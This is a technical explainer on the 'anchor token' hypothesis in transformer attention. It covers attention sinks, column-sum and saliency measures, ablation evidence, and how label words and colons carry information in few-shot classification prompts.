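# Anchor tokens in transformer attention

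## What the anchor-token claim says

An anchor token is a word, punctuation mark or special symbol that, on one account of how transformers work, collects information from the text before it and makes that information available to the tokens after it. Transformers are the neural networks behind most large language models. Their central operation, attention, mixes information from different parts of the input. In many models, a few tokens receive far more attention than the words that carry the meaning, and these are often the first token in the input, a full stop or a line break. According to the anchor-token account, this happens because such tokens come to contain a summary of their context in the model's early layers, and the later layers then draw on that summary more than on the original words.

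"Collect" is shorthand here, since a token does nothing by itself. The model performs a series of matrix multiplications, which limit what we can claim about anchor tokens.

### Attention, step by step

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the models that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden state twice. Attention adds information from the hidden states of other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, adds its own output. Only attention moves information between tokens, so anything that the hidden state of a full stop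 contains about the sentence it closes must have come through attention.

Several attention heads do this work side by side in each layer. The original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, had eight per layer. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds. A token's key therefore affects how much attention the token receives, while its value determines what other tokens get from it. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, one head computes

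softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in the original design.

QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of a query and a key. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of these vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. When d is 64, the scores therefore have a standard deviation of 8. They suspected that scores this large would leave the softmax with almost no gradient, and dividing by √d brings the standard deviation back to 1. The softmax then takes one row of scores at a time, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which divided by their sum give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The final multiplication uses these weights to average the values.

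The softmax divides each row by its total, so the weights in a row always add up to one and a head cannot attend to nothing. If every key matches badly, say with scores of −5, −5 and −5, each token still gets a third of the weight. Many explanations of why first tokens draw so much attention start from this constraint.

Researchers usually display the weights as an attention map, a grid with the attending tokens as rows and the attended tokens as columns. When many tokens attend to the same one, its column appears as a vertical stripe. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that the weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output.

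### The causal mask and what a token can hold

Models that generate text from left to right also use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. During training the model receives the whole text at once, so without the mask it could copy the next word instead of learning to predict it. The mask replaces every forbidden score with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

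Suppose an input has five tokens: the beginning token (BOS) that many models place at the start of every input, then "The", "cat", "slept" and a full stop. One head's attention map might look like the one below, where the weights are invented and dashes mark masked positions.

| Attending token | Beginning token | The | cat | slept | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning token | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
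| The | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| cat | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| slept | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first column is a vertical stripe, but the rows matter more for what each token can contain. Before the first layer, the vector for "cat" reflects only that word and perhaps its position. In the first layer it takes in values from the beginning token, from "The" and from itself, and each of those values depends on a single token. In the second layer it draws on the same three positions, none of which has taken in anything from "slept" or the full stop, because their own rows exclude those tokens too. The same holds in every later layer, so the hidden state of "cat" depends only on the first three tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) states the general rule that the output at position i is a function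 of inputs 1 to i.

The first token's row has a single entry, and the softmax of a single score is always 1, so at every layer the token takes in only its own value. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's hidden state at any layer therefore depends only on its own starting vector. If a beginning token is the same in every input, its hidden state at any given layer is the same whatever text follows, so it cannot summarise the prompt. The same is true of any longer fixed opening. If a chat model always starts from the same standing instructions (the system prompt), the hidden states of those instructions contain nothing about the user's question.

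Unlike the first token, a full stop at the end of a sentence can draw on every word before it. Only experiments can show whether it does so to any useful extent. The restriction on the first token comes from the mask, so it doesn't apply in models such as BERT, an older language model in which every token, including the first, can attend to the whole text.

The mask also makes possible the key-value cache, which many anchor-token experiments use. When a model generates a new token, the hidden states of all earlier tokens don't change, and neither do their keys and values, so software can keep these keys and values in memory and reuse them. Software can discard earlier queries because the only query used to calculate the newest token's output is its own, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows from the formula. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the work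 for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text with the cache, but would grow with the square of the length if everything were recomputed.

The key-value cache takes up more memory with every token, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. With the original transformer's dimensions, each layer has eight heads that each store a key and a value of 64 numbers, so one token adds 1,024 numbers per layer. Attention gives a new token access to the earlier text only through these stored keys and values. If anchor tokens carry a summary of their context, that summary must be in their cache entries, and a model should be able to work from those entries with much of the rest of the cache deleted.

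### Two propositions

The anchor-token claim has two parts. The first, aggregation, is that an anchor token's hidden state comes to hold information about other tokens in the shallow layers, those nearest the input. The second, attraction, is that later tokens give the anchor token a disproportionate share of their attention in the deep layers.

A token can receive a lot of attention without having gathered information from other tokens, and the reverse is also possible. In a causal model, the beginning token often receives most of the attention weight in a row, even though the mask prevents it from attending to any other token. The last token of a prompt is an example of the reverse. The model predicts the next word from that token's final hidden state, so the state must hold a good deal about the preceding text, but no later token exists yet to attend to it.

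Aggregation also comes in degrees. In Jurafsky and Martin's unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the hidden state for "it" plausibly contains information about both the chicken and the road. Almost every token after the first takes in information from earlier tokens in this way, so the claim that a full stop contains information about its sentence is close to trivial. The claim becomes interesting when the full stop holds more information than its neighbours do, or holds the particular information that the model uses later.

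A token could satisfy both propositions and still not work as the account describes, because later tokens might attend to it for reasons unrelated to the information it gathered. An attention map cannot show whether this is the case, so researchers have to block the flow of information into the token, or change what it holds, and check whether the output changes.

### How the term spread

The two-part claim comes from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2023), a paper about few-shot prompts, in which a user gives a model some worked examples before the real question. The researchers studied classification tasks, where each example ends in an answer word such as "positive" or "negative". They proposed that these label words gather information from the examples in shallow layers, and that the model extracts this information from the label words in deep layers to make its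 prediction. They tested the two halves separately, for instance by cutting off attention from the label words to the examples in the first five layers and then in the last five.

Their version of the claim covered only label words in two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and only the attention from the position where the model has to produce its answer. That attention is a single row of the attention map, so a label word could be an anchor in this sense without producing a vertical stripe.

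The stripe became part of the claim through work on vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and process them together with text. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, November 2023) reported columns of high attention in the descriptions that such models generate, often at full stops and quotation marks. It hypothesised that these were "summary tokens", which condense the text so far and guide what follows, and explicitly linked them to the anchor tokens of Wang and colleagues. The order of inference is different here, because the columns are direct evidence of attraction, while aggregation is a guess about what explains them.

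In March 2024, Chen, Zhao and colleagues also used the term in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, a paper on reducing the computation needed to run vision-language models. They found that image tokens receive little attention in deep layers, and gave as a "plausible explanation" that anchor tokens outside the image had already absorbed its content. Their discussion of the attention maps, however, states without qualification that a few anchor tokens aggregate the information from all input tokens. The strong stripes in those maps are in the system prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, the model they examined most closely, the system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from holding any information about the image. Text after the image could hold that information, as could the full stops that Huang and colleagues pointed to.

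The meaning of "shallow" had also changed by then. Wang and colleagues had intervened in the first five layers of their models, while Chen and colleagues counted only the first two of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers as shallow.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening Anchor Token*, studied hallucination, the tendency of vision-language models to describe things that are not in the image. They complained that people had discussed anchor tokens independently and with slightly different interpretations. They too described anchor tokens as aggregating knowledge and then distributing it, but their formal definition covers only the distribution. It is based on the probability that a token's information propagates to other tokens, and anchors are the few tokens that dominate attention. A token can meet that definition without having aggregated anything. In under two years, the term had come to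 refer to an attention pattern as well as the original two-part hypothesis.

Other machine learning papers use "anchor token" in unrelated senses. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses it for a token whose own attention concentrates on a few earlier positions. This is a property of the token's row in the attention map, whereas attracting attention from other tokens is a property of its column. *Context Staircase* (2026) uses the term for the one meaningful token among seven random ones in an artificial training task.

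### Anchor tokens and attention sinks

The rival description of a vertical stripe is "attention sink". Xiao, Tian and colleagues coined the term in September 2023, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, for initial tokens that collect a lot of attention regardless of their relevance. They argue that because a head's attention weights must sum to one, the head has surplus weight whenever nothing in the text matches its query well. The first tokens absorb this surplus, whether or not they have gathered information from other tokens.

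*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, defines a sink as a token with an exceptionally high attention score and little information, and insists that a high score alone is not enough. Sinks and anchors are therefore opposites in how much information they carry, though they can look identical on an attention map.

The beginning token of a causal model cannot hold a summary of the text, because the mask prevents it from attending to any later token. Full stops are much harder to classify. The survey lists delimiters, the tokens that mark boundaries in a text, among the usual sinks of causal language models, but Huang and colleagues took the same kind of token for summaries. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "uninformative". A full stop means very little as a vocabulary entry, but ten layers up, attention may have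 added a good deal of information from the sentence to its hidden state. One can learn how much only by examining that state or intervening on it.

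## How anchor tokens are found in attention maps

The search for anchor tokens usually starts with attention maps. Every head in every layer produces one map for each input, so a single sentence yields 144 maps in the standard version of BERT and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Researchers inspect some maps by eye and search the rest with a numerical score. Both methods detect attraction but not aggregation, which requires other evidence.

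### How the pattern changes with depth

On an attention map, a bright diagonal means tokens attend mainly to themselves, and a band just below it means they attend to the tokens right before them. Under a causal mask, a vertical stripe starts on the diagonal and runs down, so a full stop halfway through a text can produce a stripe at most half the height of the map.

Attention maps from early layers tend to show diagonal bands or diffuse shading, while those from later layers tend to show stripes. Su and colleagues reproduce average maps for Llama-2-7B in which tokens in the first two layers attend mostly to recent text, while every head in the deeper layers has a strong stripe at the first token. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change among the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. The first two layers spread attention across the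 whole image, and from the third layer on a few image tokens receive far more than the rest. In BERT, the stripes change position with depth. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, its early heads often attend to the special token that opens the input, its middle heads to the separator token, and its deep heads to full stops and commas.

Not every model goes from diffuse to striped attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the entropy of attention in each layer, which is zero when a row puts all its weight on one token and rises as the weight spreads out. In OPT-1.3B, entropy fell steadily from 3.91 in the first layer to 0.79 near the last, roughly the difference between attending evenly to 50 tokens and to two. LLaMA-3.2-1B was already focused in layer 3 (0.91), diffuse by layer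 8 (2.25) and focused again by layer 14 (1.02). GPT-2's entropy rose and fell across layers, and its attention ended diffuse. Low entropy also doesn't prove that a head has a stripe, since a head in which every token attends only to the one before it has zero entropy and no stripe.

### Column sums, worked by hand

Suppose an input has six tokens: the beginning token, "Cats", "sleep", a full stop, "Dogs" and "bark". The following are invented attention weights for one head in a deep layer.

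| Attending token | Beginning token | Cats | sleep | Full stop | Dogs | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning token | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cats | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | – | – |
| sleep | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Full stop | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Dogs | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | – |
| bark | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The attention map has two vertical stripes, a long one at the beginning token and a short one at the full stop. Summing the attention weights in each column gives a first measure of a stripe's strength.

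| Measure | Beginning token | Cats | sleep | Full stop | Dogs | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 3.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rows that can attend to the token | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average weight per available row | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Column sum if attention were even | 2.45 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Under Su and colleagues' threshold rule, a token is a candidate if its column sum is more than τ times the mean column sum, where τ is a number above 1 that the researcher chooses. Each row sums to 1, so the six rows sum to 6 and the mean over the six columns is always 1. A token therefore qualifies if its column sum exceeds τ. If τ is 1.05, the beginning token and the full stop qualify. If τ is 2, only the beginning token does, and if τ is 4, no token does.

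Raw sums favour early tokens, because more rows can attend to them. Gu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of available rows, so that the score of token k in a text of T tokens is

αₖ = (A₍ₖ,ₖ₎ + … + A₍T,ₖ₎) / (T − k + 1)

where A₍ᵢ,ₖ₎ is the weight that token i gives to token k. After the correction, the full stop's score is about 70% of the beginning token's, up from about 35%. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink at a token when this score exceeds 0.3. Both tokens pass in the example. They chose 0.3 by experiment and acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value. The score also tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. Their threshold is still in use: *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a type of model without ordinary attention, by first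 deriving an equivalent matrix.

The correction leaves some of the bias in place. Early rows divide their weight among fewer tokens, so a token near the start gets a large share from them even if the head has no preference. The last line of the table shows the result if every token spread its attention evenly. The beginning token's column would still add up to 2.45, which passes the survey's rule at τ = 2, and its average weight would be 0.41, which passes the 0.3 threshold. At 64 tokens, the length that Gu and colleagues used, the average would be only 0.07, so even attention would not pass the threshold. In the six-token example, though, the full stop attracts more attention relative to an even spread than the beginning token does, with 1.8 times its even share compared with 1.3 times.

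Late tokens have the opposite problem. The last token's score comes only from its own row, and the scores just before it depend on a few nearby tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, addressed this by comparing whole sentences and averaging each column only over sentences at least four places later. This removes the diagonal and its neighbours, leaving only long-distance attention.

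### What averages and cut-offs conceal

If we add a second head in which every token attends only to the beginning token, the beginning token's column sum, averaged over the two heads, rises to 4.55 and the full stop's drops to 0.55. The full stop no longer qualifies at any τ above 1, and its position-corrected score of 0.18 is also below 0.3, even though its stripe is still there in the first head. Gu and colleagues avoid this effect by scoring each head separately and reporting the share of heads in which a token passes, which here would be one in two for the full stop.

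The same thing happens in real models. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, while it translated English into four African languages. They added up the attention from each translation to its source sentence over all layers, heads and steps, and found that between 83% and 91% went to the end-of-sequence token, language tags and punctuation. When they deleted those tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, a measure of how evenly the model attends to the source rose from 36.7% to 70.7%, and differences between languages appeared that the raw averages had hidden. This correction is reasonable for studying word alignment but would be a poor choice for studying anchor tokens, because it relies on the assumption that punctuation carries nothing of interest.

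Averaging over positions can also give misleading results. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention declines with distance and found that LLaMA-3.2-1B gave a token 100 places back about 3.7 times as much attention as a token five places back. This was an artifact of their sampling. At exactly 100 places back, the target position was the beginning of the text, and the stripe there dominated the average, so they excluded the measurement.

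Heads differ enough for these choices to matter. In the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, one of the 40 heads in layer 36 had sharp peaks at a few sentences. They searched for such heads by computing the kurtosis of each head's column scores, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), so the peaks were not just noise.

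A high τ can rule out some anchors because of their position alone. A token's column sum can't exceed the number of tokens that can attend to it. Su and colleagues mention 1,000 as a value of τ from earlier work. At that setting, no token in the second half of a 2,000-token text could qualify, so the rule would find beginning tokens but miss most full stops.

Tang, Zhuang and colleagues compare each image token's score with the highest score instead of the mean, leaving out each token's attention to itself. They call tokens above one twentieth of the maximum "salient" and those above one half "sink" tokens. They take salient tokens to be meaningful and sink tokens to be nearly meaningless. In the six-token example, the lower cut-off would select five tokens and the higher one only the beginning token, with the full stop slightly below the cut-off. The scores alone don't justify calling salient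 tokens meaningful and sink tokens nearly meaningless.

### Weight times value

However accurately a stripe is measured, it shows only the attention weights, and a head's output also depends on the value vectors they multiply. In the last row of the example, "bark" gives the full stop a weight of 0.50 and "Dogs" a weight of 0.15. If the full stop's value vector has a length of 0.2 and that of "Dogs" a length of 4, their contributions have lengths of 0.10 and 0.60, so the contribution from "Dogs" is six times as large even though its weight is less than a third of the full stop's.

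Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a method. For each pair of tokens they computed

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight, f(x) is the attended token's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it, and the double bars stand for length. They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's special tokens, full stops and commas had large weights, as earlier researchers had reported, but their contributions were generally small. Weight and vector length tended to cancel out. For the separator token the rank correlation between them was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most also took the shortest vectors from it. For full stops and commas the correlation was −0.25, and for ordinary tokens it was close to zero.

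These results fit the idea that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to add. They are weaker evidence about full stops, and they come from a model without a causal mask. Vector length is also an imperfect measure of information, since a short vector can point in a direction that strongly affects a later layer, and two long ones can cancel out. The pattern does recur in a causal model, LLaMA3-8B, where Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than average.

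### Adding the gradient

Saliency scores take the direction of the value vector into account as well. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for label words, the score for the flow from token j to token i in layer l is

Iₗ(i, j) = Σₕ | Aₕ,ₗ(i, j) × ∂L/∂Aₕ,ₗ(i, j) |

where A is the attention weight, L is the model's loss on the task (a number that is high when it gives the right answer a low probability) and the sum runs over the heads h. The gradient ∂L/∂A is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight estimates what would happen if the weight went to zero. With a weight of 0.50 and a gradient of −0.2, the product is −0.10, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.10.

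A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the gradient for a weight is the dot product of the value vector v_j and the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at token i. If the value vector is close to zero, or points in a direction that has no effect on the loss, the saliency is close to zero even when the stripe is bright. Unlike a norm-weighted map of one layer, the calculation also accounts for what happens to the information in later layers. It gives each pair of tokens a score, so researchers can use it to test both halves of the anchor claim. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over pairs in which a label word attends to earlier words, and separately over pairs in which the answer position attends to a label word.

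The estimate is only reliable for small changes, though, and removing half of a row's weight is a large one. It also treats each weight as if it could change alone, but the softmax would redistribute the lost weight to other tokens. The absolute value hides whether a weight helped or hurt the right answer. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues sum the heads before taking the absolute value, while Wang and colleagues take it for each head first, so two heads with scores of 0.3 and −0.3 give 0 in the former version and 0.6 in the latter. In either version, a high score shows that some flow between two tokens affects the answer, but not what information flowed.

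### Which evidence tests which half

Researchers can find out what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the text, such as whether the sentence was positive, from that state alone. If a probe does well on a full stop's hidden state, and better than on the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, that is good evidence of aggregation. But the model may never use that information.

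Ablation tests whether a model uses an anchor token. Researchers block part of the computation and measure how the output changes. Blocking a full stop's attention to its sentence tests whether the full stop gathers information from that sentence, and blocking later tokens' attention to the full stop tests whether the model depends on that attention. Wang and colleagues set attention weights to zero, which reduces the total amount a token takes in. Lowering the scores before the softmax instead shifts the weight to other tokens. Either method may put the model in a state it never encountered in training, and the output may then get worse for reasons that have little to do with the missing information.

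Activation patching is more specific. One could run a model on "The film was dull." and on "The film was superb.", then replace the full stop's hidden state in the first run with the one from the second. If the model's output becomes more positive about the film, the hidden state carried the sentiment and later layers used it. If nothing changes, the hidden state may still carry the sentiment, because later tokens can also attend directly to "dull".

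The table runs from the weakest evidence for the whole account to the strongest.

| Evidence | Aggregation | Attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and column sums | Not tested | Measured directly |
| Norm-weighted attention | Amount taken in, but not its content | Measured, with short vectors discounted |
| Saliency | Estimated effect of what flows into the token | Estimated effect of what flows out |
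| Probes | Information present in the hidden state | Not tested |
| Ablation | Tested by blocking the token's view of its context | Dependence tested by blocking later tokens' view of it |
| Activation patching | Tests what the state carries and whether the model uses it | Tested only indirectly |

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The doubts about stripes belong to an older argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word. The rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They also searched for weights that differed as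 much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", but the prediction was the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. When they trained models to produce alternative weights, the results were less extreme. They gave both the original and alternative weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. The original weights gave much better results on film reviews (an accuracy measure called F1 was 0.91, against 0.70), but the two sets performed equally well on one set of medical records. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation of an output without being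 the only one. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reached a conclusion closer to Jain and Wallace's. In its tests, the item with the highest weight usually mattered more than one with a lower weight, but removing it often had little effect.

Jain and Wallace also tested a simple model that did not mix words before the attention layer, and its correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the lower figure, because each of its hidden states could contain information from the whole text. Attention to "was" might then be attention to information about "waste". This mixing makes attention weights a bad guide to which words matter, and transformers have the same problem if the anchor-token account is right.

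Recent tests intervene on the model instead of relying on correlations. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the heads with the strongest stripes at the beginning token had almost no effect on a multiple-choice exam. When they removed many such heads together, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma's average accuracy over eight tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama's fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and it became much worse at predicting ordinary text. A bright stripe in these heads mostly indicates that the head is doing little. This finding doesn't extend to stripes at full stops, which can hold information about their context.

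Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3. At every step, they blocked the most-attended token in each head of one middle layer in one test, and of three layers in another. Over 553 prompts, the images matched their descriptions as well as before in both tests, but they changed about six times as much as when Wu and Summa blocked the same number of random tokens. Dangal and Shakya tried the reverse in language models, increasing attention to function words and punctuation, and saw no consistent improvement.

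Bogdan and colleagues found more support for using attention to identify anchors. To measure how much each sentence affected what followed, they had a reasoning model regenerate its solutions to maths problems 100 times from that sentence onwards. Sentences that received more attention from the heads with sharp peaks tended to have more effect, but the correlation was only 0.22, across 20 solutions by one model. Removing those heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, the opposite of what Sok and colleagues found for stripes at the beginning token. One likely reason is that a sentence in the middle of a solution, unlike the beginning token, can hold information that later steps need.

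## Label words in few-shot prompts

Anchor tokens got their name from few-shot prompts. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain the line "Review: a dull, endless film Sentiment: Negative", a similar line for a good film, and a third review that stops after "Sentiment:", where the model has to supply the next word. In this process, called in-context learning, the model's weights don't change, so anything it picks up from the two examples must reach the final colon through attention.

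### Three flows of information

Wang and colleagues studied which route that information takes. Their main model was GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They had it classify film reviews by sentiment, questions by the kind of answer they call for, news articles by topic, and dialogues by emotion. Each prompt had one example per class. They ran 1,000 test inputs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

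Wang and colleagues computed a saliency score for every pair of tokens in every layer by multiplying the attention weight by its gradient. The version of their paper published in December 2023 sums the scores across heads before taking the absolute value, and a footnote reports similar results with the order reversed. The researchers then averaged the scores over three groups of pairs. In the table, pₖ is the position of a label word, q is the final position, where the model has to answer, and (i, j) stands for information flowing from token j to token i. The last column counts the pairs in an imaginary 20-token prompt with label words at positions 8 and 16.

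| Measure | Flow | Pairs in the average | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_wp | From earlier text into the label words | (pₖ, j) with j < pₖ | 22 |
| S_pq | From the label words into the answer position | (q, pₖ) | 2 |
| S_ww | Between all other words | Every remaining (i, j) with j < i | 166 |

Wang and colleagues measured the average strength of information flow from the demonstration text to the label words (S_wp), from the label words to the position where the model makes its prediction (S_pq), and among the remaining words (S_ww). In the shallow layers, S_wp was high and S_pq was low, while in the deep layers S_pq dominated. Both usually exceeded S_ww. From these results, they hypothesized that label words gather information from the demonstrations in the shallow layers, and that the model uses this information in the deep layers to make its prediction.

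Some of the switch follows from the architecture, though. In the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position's row of attention weights, so every gradient in a label word's row is exactly zero, and so is S_wp. The benchmark is also easy to beat in deep layers, because most of the 166 pairs in S_ww are outside the final position's row too. Comparing S_pq with the flow from other words into the final position would have been a harder test.

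### Blocking the label words

Wang and colleagues then set to zero all attention from the label words to earlier tokens, either in the first five layers or in the last five, and checked whether the model still predicted the same label. Blocking this attention in the first five layers considerably changed the predictions of both GPT2-XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), while blocking it in the last five made almost no difference.

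In the published paper, Wang and colleagues controlled for the damage that zeroing weights can do by itself. They isolated random non-label words, and the output barely changed, even in the first five layers. Unlike most words, label words therefore depend on their early context in a way that matters for the answer.

It is less clear what the label words get from that context. For one news article in the paper, GPT2-XL's five most likely next tokens were normally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After the early blocking, they were a line break, "The", "Google", the end-of-text marker and "A". The predicted label was still "World", because the prediction compares only the four permitted labels, but the model no longer gave topic words much probability. The blocking cut the label words off from both the content of their articles and the fact that they came after "Answer:",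 so either loss could cause a drop in agreement.

The result for the last five layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Blocking a label word's row in the last layer cannot change the answer, for the reason given above, and any effect of blocking it in the four layers before that has few layers left in which to reach the final position. The experiment does rule out gathering in the late layers. Wang and colleagues also varied how many layers they blocked, starting from the first layer or the last, and found that blocking deep layers still had a negligible effect. They did not block a band of middle layers on its own.

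Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with labels that have no connection to the task. GPT2-XL and GPT-J did no better than guessing when "A" and "B" replaced "Positive" and "Negative", so they used LLaMA-33B, which reached 83.0% accuracy with eight examples per class. Early blocking again had the larger effect. Since "A" doesn't mean anything positive by itself, the model must have used the prompt to connect the letter to positive reviews.

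### Reading the label words

To test the second half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues summed the attention from the final position to each label word across heads and used it to predict the model's own answer. They scored this prediction with the AUC, which here is roughly the chance that the label the model chose received more attention than a label it didn't choose. An AUC of 0.5 means no relation. The AUC approached 0.8 in the deep layers of both models.

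They also kept a running total of the amount by which each layer's AUC exceeded 0.5, divided it by the total for the whole network, and found that the shallow layers accounted for almost none of it. They describe this as the layers' contribution to the prediction, but it only adds up correlations. We would expect a high AUC if attending to "Positive" simply copies that word into the answer. Copying would not require "Positive" to contain any information about its review, except whatever is needed to make the final position attend to the right label.

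This is where the keys come in. For two label words with keys k₁ and k₂, and a query vector q at the final position, the ratio of the attention weights in one head is

A₁ / A₂ = exp( q · (k₁ − k₂) / √d )

which has the form of a logistic regression, with the difference between the keys as its coefficients. If two label words have similar keys, the head can't tell them apart. Wang and colleagues checked this on the question task. The two labels whose keys were closest, along the directions in which the queries vary, were "Description" and "Entity", and these were also the two that GPT2-XL confused most.

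Multiplying the attention to each label word by a factor learned from four extra examples per class raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Most of the gain came from film reviews (61% to 90%) and dialogues (15% to 42%). The attention to label words clearly affects the answer, but a factor that only corrects the model's preference for one label would also raise accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested both halves at once with a compression experiment. They processed the examples in advance, kept the hidden states of a few tokens at every layer, and had the model classify new inputs using only those states. When they kept only the label words, without formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", the model tended to answer with common words like "the", so they kept the formatting tokens in every condition. Agreement in the table is the share of inputs on which the model gave the same label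 as with the full prompt.

| What remained of the examples | GPT2-XL agreement | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J agreement | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 51.9% | 100% | 56.8% |
| Hidden states of formatting and label words | 79.5% | 45.0% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| Hidden states of formatting and random other words | 49.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 57.5% | 41.7% | 71.1% | 52.3% |
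| Formatting and label words as plain text | 51.1% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 40.8% |

The last row is the most informative control. It contains the same tokens as the second row but without the information from the examples, and agreement is far lower. So the retained hidden states did hold information about the deleted text, but it may not have been in the label words. The second row also includes the colon just before each label, which had access to the whole review. The random-word conditions don't show which tokens held the information, because they keep the colons but remove the labels that the model needs to copy.

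### The colon before the label

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave that colon a central role in their account of the same process, *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They worked with two sizes each of Llama 3 and Falcon and six classification datasets, with four examples per prompt. In their account, the model first encodes each input text on the colon, the token before the label, and then copies that encoding to the label word. Finally, it compares the label words with the encoding of the new text and copies the ones that match.

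To find where the model encodes the text, researchers ran 512 texts through it and through a separate network designed to represent whole sentences. For each text, they listed the 64 nearest neighbours in each set of vectors and measured how much the two lists overlapped, which would be 12.5% by chance. In Llama 3 70B, the colon's hidden state gave the highest overlap, which rose over roughly the first 28 of the model's 80 layers and then stayed high. Label words gave less overlap, even though the measure is biased towards them. Texts with the same label share a label word, so their vectors cluster before the model has processed anything.

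Some of the information encoded on the colon is later copied to the label word. Cho and colleagues replaced the labels with "A", "B" and "C" to remove any head start from the labels' meanings, and found that the label word's hidden state came to resemble the colon's once the encoding on the colon was complete. A classifier trained only on colons could also partly recover the text's class from the label word, up to about layer 35. Whether the label was right or wrong for its text made little difference to the copying.

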